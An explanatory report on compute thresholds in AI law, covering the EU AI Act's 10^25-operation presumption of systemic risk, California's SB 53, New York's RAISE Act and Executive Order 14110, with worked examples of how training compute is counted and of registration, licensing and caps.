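# Compute thresholds in AI law: licensing, registration and caps in US states and the European Union

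## What a compute threshold is and what crossing it can require

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, spent on training an AI model, above which a legal rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that set the threshold at 10^26 operations and call models above it "frontier models". Legislators in several other American states have introduced frontier AI bills. The threshold determines only which models a law covers. Requirements for those models vary widely across laws, bills and proposals: some have the developer publish a document, others would make it wait for a permit, and a few would forbid the training.

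### Operations and speed

These AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed design. During training, a computer runs a piece of data through the model, measures the error in the model's prediction, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across an enormous body of data. This process consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

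That total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a data centre computes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. It is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at that speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. By the same arithmetic, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year, or 50,000 of them ten or eleven weeks, and longer in practice because real training runs fall short of the rated speed. Both runs count the same under a threshold on training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations per second, although the thresholds it compares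 are totals.

The thresholds 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations recur in the laws. The highest is ten times the second and a thousand times the lowest. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the figures for named models are mostly estimates. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. In the EU, the basic duties on general-purpose models start at about 10^23. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, from 2023, which is about twice the EU's higher threshold of 10^25. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can only list models for which it has an estimate, so the true number above 10^26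 is probably larger.

### Why lawmakers count compute

The case for counting operations rests on what researchers call scaling laws. As developers use more compute to train a model, its loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in a fairly regular way. Lower loss has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when people misuse them, and more people come to rely on them, which makes their failures more serious.

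Using training compute as a proxy for risk relies on three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none is tight. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. How much harm a capability leads to also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well hospitals, networks and public institutions withstand an attack. Although Heim and Koessler argue in favour of thresholds, they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

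Lawmakers have accepted the crudeness for practical reasons, and timing is probably the most important. If a law is to govern how a company trains a model, the company has to know beforehand whether the law covers it. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins. Training at this scale takes tens of thousands of chips and a budget in the millions at least, and no company commits that much without working out how many operations the planned design and data will need. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model to test. Belfield points out that developers and governments often learn of a capability only after training has finished, or even after release, and by then somebody may already have stolen the model.

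Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check that usage without seeing the training data or the model's design. The method is not fully settled, and Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard way to count compute. They thought this was acceptable because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so small differences in method would hardly matter. They are more concerned about which training stages to count. They would count only the main run, while a recital of the AI Act also includes later work such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on selected material.

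Finally, training with more compute costs more money, so a high threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They call their assumed rental price optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and all the experiments before the final run. University groups and most start-ups stay below such a threshold. But the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers.

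### The 2023 proposals and Executive Order 14110

Much of the thinking behind these laws appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that these capabilities can arise without warning, and that developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a widely used model or to stop its abilities from spreading. They wanted safety standards, reporting that would let regulators see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, which could go as far as licensing.

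They treated a very large amount of computation as a tentative first way to find the models that might matter, to be refined later because good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of them preferred a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with more compute than the systems already deployed.

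In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a fixed compute threshold. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a sufficiently powerful "dual-use foundation model". The reports had to cover ongoing and planned training, the physical and digital security around it, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The same section set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running continuously at that speed would complete 10^26 operations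 in about twelve days.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to wait for approval. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its power to gather information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial readiness for defence. It sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a standing requirement for quarterly reports. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the bureau judged that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). According to CSIS, 10^26 is still the reference point for most state bills.

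### Six consequences and three questions

Crossing a compute threshold can have six kinds of legal consequence, which people often confuse in public debate. Opponents may call a reporting duty a licence, for example, and supporters may call a licence a safety check. The consequences can be distinguished by whether the duty begins before training, whether an authority can refuse permission, and whether compute is capped even for developers who have permission.

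| Consequence | Definition | Does a duty begin before training? | Can an authority refuse? | Is there an amount that no permission covers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | A legal conclusion about the model that holds unless the developer proves otherwise | Depends on the duties that follow from the conclusion | It can reject the developer's proof, but not the training | No |
| Disclosure | A duty to publish stated information or give it to an authority | Usually not | No | No |
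| Audit | A duty to have an independent examiner check the developer's practices | Usually not | No | No |
| Registration | A duty to file information with an authority before or while acting | Yes, where the law covers planned training | Not on the merits | No |
| Licence | A permission that the developer must obtain first | Yes, for a licence to train | Yes, and it can also revoke | Not by itself |
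| Cap | An amount of compute above which the law forbids training | Yes | There is nothing to apply for | Yes |

Quillback, a hypothetical company, is about to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one. Its annual revenue is $2 billion, so it also counts as a "large frontier developer" in California and New York, where that class starts at $500 million.

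Under a presumption, the law assumes that a model above the compute threshold has the abilities that worry the regulator. The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations works this way. Quillback may try to show that its model lacks those abilities despite its size. If it fails, it must still evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. These duties take money and staff time, but they don't require Quillback to get anyone's permission for the training run.

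A disclosure law doesn't change when Quillback can start training. Quillback writes down how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model from theft, publishes the document, and trains. California's SB 53 works mainly this way. The state can penalise a company that publishes nothing or publishes falsehoods, but no official has to approve the document before training starts. An audit duty adds an outside examiner who checks whether Quillback follows its document. California and New York ended up requiring developers only to disclose whether they use outside assessors, while Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved, makes the audit compulsory. A bad audit may lead to a fine or a lawsuit, but it doesn't by itself stop a training run.

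Registration can be required before a training run begins, as it would have been under the federal rule proposed in 2024. Suppose Quillback planned to start a run in June. In its notice of 15 April, it would have had to list every run above 10^26 operations that it planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, which Quillback would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau could have returned an incomplete filing and demanded a new one within 14 days, but if the filing was complete, the proposal gave it no power to forbid the run because it considered the model too dangerous. New York's RAISE Act also requires a filing with the state.

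Under a licensing regime, Quillback needs permission before it starts a run. Belfield describes how a notification regime could grow into a licensing one: companies first notify the government of a planned run, later they must submit a risk assessment with the notice, and eventually the regulator must approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The paperwork might look much the same at each stage, but at the last stage the regulator can refuse the run if it judges the risks too high.

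Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. If only deployment needed a licence, Quillback could train a model at 2 × 10^26 operations without one but would need permission to sell it, much as a drug company develops a medicine before seeking approval. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this might not be enough, because thieves can take a model before its release, companies use new models internally long before the public sees them, and some models may never be meant for release. A development licence would address this by setting conditions on the training run, such as security against theft and a prior risk assessment. They see risks in licensing too: it could concentrate power in the few firms that hold licences, regulators could come to depend on the companies they oversee, and governments could abuse the power to refuse licences.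 They consider licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warn that applying them to the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

Under a cap, a developer can't apply for permission to exceed the limit. If the law forbids training above 10^26 operations, Quillback must halve its run or abandon it, however good its security and risk assessment are. If the cap is 10^27, the project can go ahead, subject to any other duties that apply. A cap can also be relative. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one of several safety standards, a limit on jumps in compute, expressed as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe" and adjusted for better algorithms. If that model had used 5 × 10^25 operations and the permitted multiple were three, the ceiling would be 1.5 × 10^26, and Quillback's run would exceed it this year,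 though perhaps not next year. If a regulator can waive a cap case by case, the cap is in effect a licensing system with a strict default.

A statute's name for a duty doesn't settle what kind of duty it is. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to "register", yet Anderljung and colleagues count it among the regimes that require approval at the development stage, because it includes security risk assessments meant to keep unsuitable people out. A disclosure law can also be mistaken for a licensing law if its penalties include exclusion from the market. Such a penalty can stop a company as surely as a revoked licence, but it applies only after a breach, and the company can avoid it by complying.

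Most enacted compute thresholds trigger duties rather than forbid training. Quillback could lawfully carry out its run under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act if it met their requirements. Licences to train and caps appear in bills and proposals, not in these laws. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding versions failed and lighter ones, close to what large developers already did voluntarily, became law. Politics explains much of this, but Heim and Koessler also give a reason based on measurement: the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and final the duties it triggers should be. They would use compute as a first filter, much as the EU's Digital Services Act picks out online platforms with 45 million monthly users for closer assessment, and let tests of the model itself decide which safeguards it needs. *The California Report on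 Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, also treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and its examples of what they might trigger are disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. If such a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would delay the model by months under a licence and prevent it from being built under a cap.

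## How training compute is counted

A finished model doesn't show how much compute was used to train it, so the developer has to work out the figure. It can start from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, allow either method, or any other that is accurate enough. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which operations to count is harder, and can determine whether the law applies to a model near a threshold.

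### Counting from the model's design

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. For each training token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes about six operations per parameter per token:

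training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The Commission's more general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Unused parameters add no operations, so the developer of a mixture of experts should count only the parameters active on each token. The dense-model formula also omits some operations that grow with the length of text the model processes at once, so it underestimates compute for models trained on very long documents.

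Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 4% below the American threshold.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23. Only the smaller model exceeds 10^23, the figure the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still treats that figure as current.

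### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. A cluster of 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. It needs 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 operations. The same cluster would finish the run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations in about 139 days, so about six more days of training would bring that model to the American threshold.

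If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers, at least for an outsider. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and utilisation of 50%, which gives a total of about 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the 10^23 threshold.

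The developer should know its utilisation much better than outsiders do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for operations, although Nvidia didn't design the counters to resist tampering.

### Which operations belong in the total

Under the AI Act's recital on the threshold, training compute includes compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the large first run that builds a model's general abilities), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

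New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended text of bill A. 9449, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

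Whether a law counts reinforcement learning can determine whether it covers a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. If the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model adds reinforcement learning that uses 10% more compute, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in New York. If the law counted only the first run, it would not cover the model.

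A law that names reinforcement learning may still leave unclear which operations count. Reinforcement learning involves both generating attempts and updating the parameters, and developers may discard most of the attempts. If generation took two thirds of the operations in this example, counting the updates alone would bring the total to only 9.92 × 10^25. New York's phrase, "computing for" reinforcement learning, seems broad enough to cover both. The Commission's annex on training compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule would probably cover both too, because the model learns from the attempts.

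The table compares the Commission's guidelines, as they apply to the 10^25 threshold, with New York's definition of a frontier model.

| Compute spent on | EU: Commission's guidelines | New York: RAISE Act definition |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but within the general rule | Counts |
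| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |
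| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | None stated |

The repeated calculations listed in the table can change whether a model reaches the threshold. A backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again. A developer that recalculated everything would in effect make an extra forward pass, performing about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. In the first example, the chips would then perform 1.28 × 10^26 operations, while the design formula would still give 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission's rule excludes repeated work, so the lower figure is correct, and a developer using the hardware method has to leave that work out of its utilisation figure. New York's definition refers to the computing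 power used in training, which on a literal reading could include repeated work. Full recalculation is an extreme case, but the model in the first example would reach the threshold with only 4% more operations.

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the EU's threshold. If the developer's own larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, had generated 5 trillion of those tokens, that would add 4 × 10^24 operations, because generating text requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token. The total would then be 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the larger model had generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer had kept the best half, all 10 trillion would count, and the total would be 1.43 × 10^25.

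This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The Commission counts the compute used to produce the outputs but not the compute used to train the larger model, which may be many times greater. It also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If the 5 trillion tokens in the example were freely available online, the count would drop back to 6.3 × 10^24, although the smaller model would be the same.

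The Commission uses a narrower count for models without systemic risk, including when it applies its 10^23 criterion. It counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so a small developer doesn't have to trace the origin of its synthetic data.

Running the finished model for users adds nothing to the total under either law. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU's threshold and the one in the revoked executive order as not covering this inference compute. Under the EU's rules, a forward pass counts if the answer goes into a training set but not if it goes to a customer, although the operation is physically the same.

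### Error and timing

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document its assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. New York's definitions do not include a margin of error or a method for counting compute.

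Heim and Koessler's view that small differences in method hardly matter is sound for the leading companies. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run rises by 10% in less than four weeks, so those companies will soon be far above any fixed threshold. The view applies less well to a developer whose model is just below the threshold, because counting a single additional training stage can put the model over it.

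The Commission expects a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the planned total exceeds 10^25, the duty to notify can already apply, and the developer reports its figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated. If the plan stays below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats the developer's later work on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 would cross the threshold if its developer spent another 1.5 × 10^24 on improving it. A plan can also be enough in New York, where the law covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" the necessary compute.

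These interpretations come from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has said it will follow the guidelines when it does, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

### Low precision, discarded runs and merged models

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Many AI chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, though less precisely. If the cluster of 20,000 chips doubled its peak speed by switching to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 72 days instead of 145. The developer would need to use the 8-bit peak speed in the hardware formula, because the 16-bit figure would give half the true total. The formula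 based on the model's design needs no adjustment.

New York expressly counts integer arithmetic, which uses whole numbers, but its treatment in the EU is less settled. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision doesn't address integers. A company that trained a model largely in integer arithmetic could argue that most of that computation falls outside the European count. This has mattered little so far, because developers train mainly in floating point and use integers more often to run finished models efficiently.

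Discarded work counts in the EU only if the final model depends on it. If a developer abandons a training run and starts again from random parameters, the Commission does not count the first run, because it helped the second only through what people learnt from it. The Commission also excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data, but includes rejected samples from a successful round. This distinction is reasonable, since choosing the best ten of a hundred samples requires generating all hundred, but developers will sometimes find it hard to tell whether a round failed or succeeded with many samples rejected.

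Compute from an abandoned training run counts if the developer uses that run's parameters as the starting point for the next one. New York's definition includes the "original training run" and doesn't mention abandoned runs. It probably covers a run that the developer interrupted and resumed, but it doesn't seem to cover one that produced none of the final model's parameters.

Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. Averaging takes very little compute, but the Commission adds up the training compute of the original models. Merging two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Merged models often share a base model. A developer might train a base model with 5 × 10^24 operations, make two specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and merge them. The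 total is 7 × 10^24 if the base counts once, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The Commission's guidelines don't address this case. Counting the base once seems right, because the developer performed those operations only once.

New York's text is harder to apply to mergers because it refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular. A regulator could treat a merger as a material modification of one of the models, but the definition doesn't specify whether the compute used to train the other should then be added.

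### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose a small firm downloads another company's model and fine-tunes it on legal documents. The model has 500 billion active parameters, and the original developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The firm uses 1 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 1/40,000 of the original compute.

In New York the adapted model is probably still a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. But the state legislature defined a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the threshold. The firm itself used 3 × 10^21 operations, so it isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have a frontier developer's duties.

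The words about what the person has used are hard to reconcile with counting the whole 1.2 × 10^26 toward the firm's total. The argument for counting it all is that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes the original run. But that reading would also cover almost anyone who adapts a large open model, so the clause would have very little effect.

The exclusion can also apply to wealthy companies. Such a company could use 9 × 10^25 operations to retrain the same model, bringing the total to 2.1 × 10^26, and still not be a frontier developer of the resulting model, because its own share is below 10^26.

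In the EU, the Commission's indicative test treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version, and so responsible for it under the Act, if the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 4 × 10^25. The small firm would have to do about 13,000 times as much training to reach it. The company that used 9 × 10^25 is well above it, so the EU would treat it as a provider, although New York would not treat it as a frontier developer.

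The Commission made the test relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. When the modification trains the same active parameters as the original run, the number of parameters cancels out, and the test is whether the second company used more than a third as many tokens as the first, which in this case would be more than 13 trillion. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed that threshold, and its *General FAQ* presents the rule as one that does not affect most fine-tuning. If the second company fine-tunes through the original company's online service and never holds the parameters, the Commission must first decide which company made the modification. It does so case by case and considers control over the parameters an important factor.

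If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure in the one-third test with the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this gives a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one twelfth of the limit based on the original's actual compute in this example. A company that spent 10^25 operations on the modification would therefore become a provider if it couldn't estimate the original's compute, but not if it knew the figure was 1.2 × 10^26. This gives companies a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, or at least to try to estimate it. The small firm is far below both limits.

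The one-third rule leaves a gap near the 10^25 threshold. For example, one company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which carries no presumption of systemic risk, and a second company might add 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company normally doesn't become a provider, because its addition is only 31% of the original, and the first company doesn't have to count work that someone else did independently. If the second company had added 3 × 10^24, or 37.5%, it would have become the provider of a model of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and would have had to notify the Commission.

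## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models normally start at about 10^23 operations, and its stricter class, for models with systemic risk, starts above 10^25. The European Commission can remove a model above 10^25 from the stricter class or add a model below it. The Commission's online text of the Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out the classification rules in *Article 51* and *Article 52*.

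### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of tasks competently, display "significant generality" and be able to form part of many different systems or applications. The definition applies however a company sells or releases the model, but it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It contains no number, so a developer can't tell from the Act alone how general a model has to be.

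The European Commission's guidelines also set a compute threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission considers that amount typical of models with one billion parameters trained on large datasets. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, and the law firm Freshfields noted that the increase would cover fewer models than companies had expected.

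The 10^23 criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or enlarges images stays outside the rules however much compute its training took. A model below 10^23 can still be general-purpose if it handles many kinds of task well.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free release can count as placing it on the market. So can internal use, at least where the company needs the model to deliver a product or service to others in the EU, or where the model affects the rights of people there. The Act would probably not apply to Quillback, the hypothetical company with a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations, if it never offered the model or anything that depended on it in the EU.

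Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

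### From 10^25 operations to systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If a model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it has high impact capabilities and classifies it as having systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

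The presumption ties a fixed number of operations to a standard that changes as models improve. The most advanced models of 2024 were no longer the most advanced in 2026, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. A company could therefore train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and exceed the threshold with a system well behind the leaders. Another company with better methods might match the leaders using 8 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold.

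On a literal reading of Article 51, this second model already belongs in the class, because the presumption is only one way to establish high-impact capabilities. In practice, however, the Commission doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated their model.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement.

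Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined when a developer can reasonably be said to know that a model will reach the threshold. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, is one of several that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position. They estimate that a developer is sufficiently certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They recommend that the company notify the regulator three times: when it settles its compute allocation, after training, and when the model is final. They concede that the regulator would learn little about risk from the first notice, because there would be no trained model to examine.

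Suppose Quillback settles its plan on 1 June and intends to start training on 22 June. Its notice is due by 15 June at the latest. The notification is a registration because, under the Act, Quillback can start on the 22nd whether or not the Commission has replied.

A provider might also understate its compute or not report it. Erben and colleagues suggested that notices include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. Officials could then calculate the total from both the hardware and the design, and investigate any large discrepancy. They could also look into models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues recommended measures including protected channels for whistleblowers. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways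 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). If the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it can designate the model itself.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public, and neither does any individual notification, rebuttal or designation. Providers may still have sent notices, since the Act doesn't require those to be published. But outsiders can't check which models the Commission treats as having systemic risk, or whether any provider has successfully rebutted the presumption.

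### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission of its model, Article 52 lets it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. The Commission's example is evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of those recorded in the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider. If its arguments don't persuade the Commission, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

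Safety measures generally don't help a provider rebut the presumption. If a provider has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons, for example, the Commission regards that as a way of managing a systemic risk that the model still presents. The provider would have to show that the model presents no such risk even without the safeguards. The rule is sensible because people sometimes get round safeguards, and someone who steals the parameters may be able to remove them.

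Under Article 52, the provider submits its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training begins, but the best evidence of low capability comes from tests of the finished model. The Commission has eased this problem by saying that it may consider information the provider sends later. Its decision can also allow for uncertainty and set conditions for reassessing the model.

A pending rebuttal doesn't postpone the provider's duties. They apply as soon as the model meets the condition in Article 51, and an accepted rebuttal ends them only from the day of acceptance. If a company files its evidence in March and the Commission accepts it in July, the company has to comply from March to July.

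Quillback would have little chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at twenty times the threshold, unless the training had gone badly wrong. A company whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations and scored far below the leading models would have a better case. If the threshold stays where it is, more companies should be able to make that case each year, since they only have to show that their models lag behind the most advanced ones. The word "exceptionally", however, suggests that legislators expected few successful rebuttals. If many providers had good arguments, it would make more sense for the Commission to raise the threshold than to hear them one by one.

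### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts. In either case, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

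The annex has seven criteria. Three concern the model's size and training: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. Two concern what the model can do: the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results in benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern its reach: its impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the number of registered end users. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models behind AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

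The Commission can designate some models that a compute threshold misses. If a developer used distillation to produce a model of 5 × 10^24 operations that matched the leading systems, the Commission could designate it based on its test results. It could do the same if one company trained a model to just below 10^25 operations and another took it just above, and neither had to notify. Reach also matters because a fault in a mediocre model can do widespread damage if enough people depend on it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another Joint Research Centre study, which proposes a method for counting a model's users so that regulators could apply this criterion.

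After six months, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The main weakness of designation is that the Commission has to find the model and gather evidence about it, perhaps after its release, whereas a provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission itself, often before training.

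### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and current tools, and the evaluation must include red-team testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns, which include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

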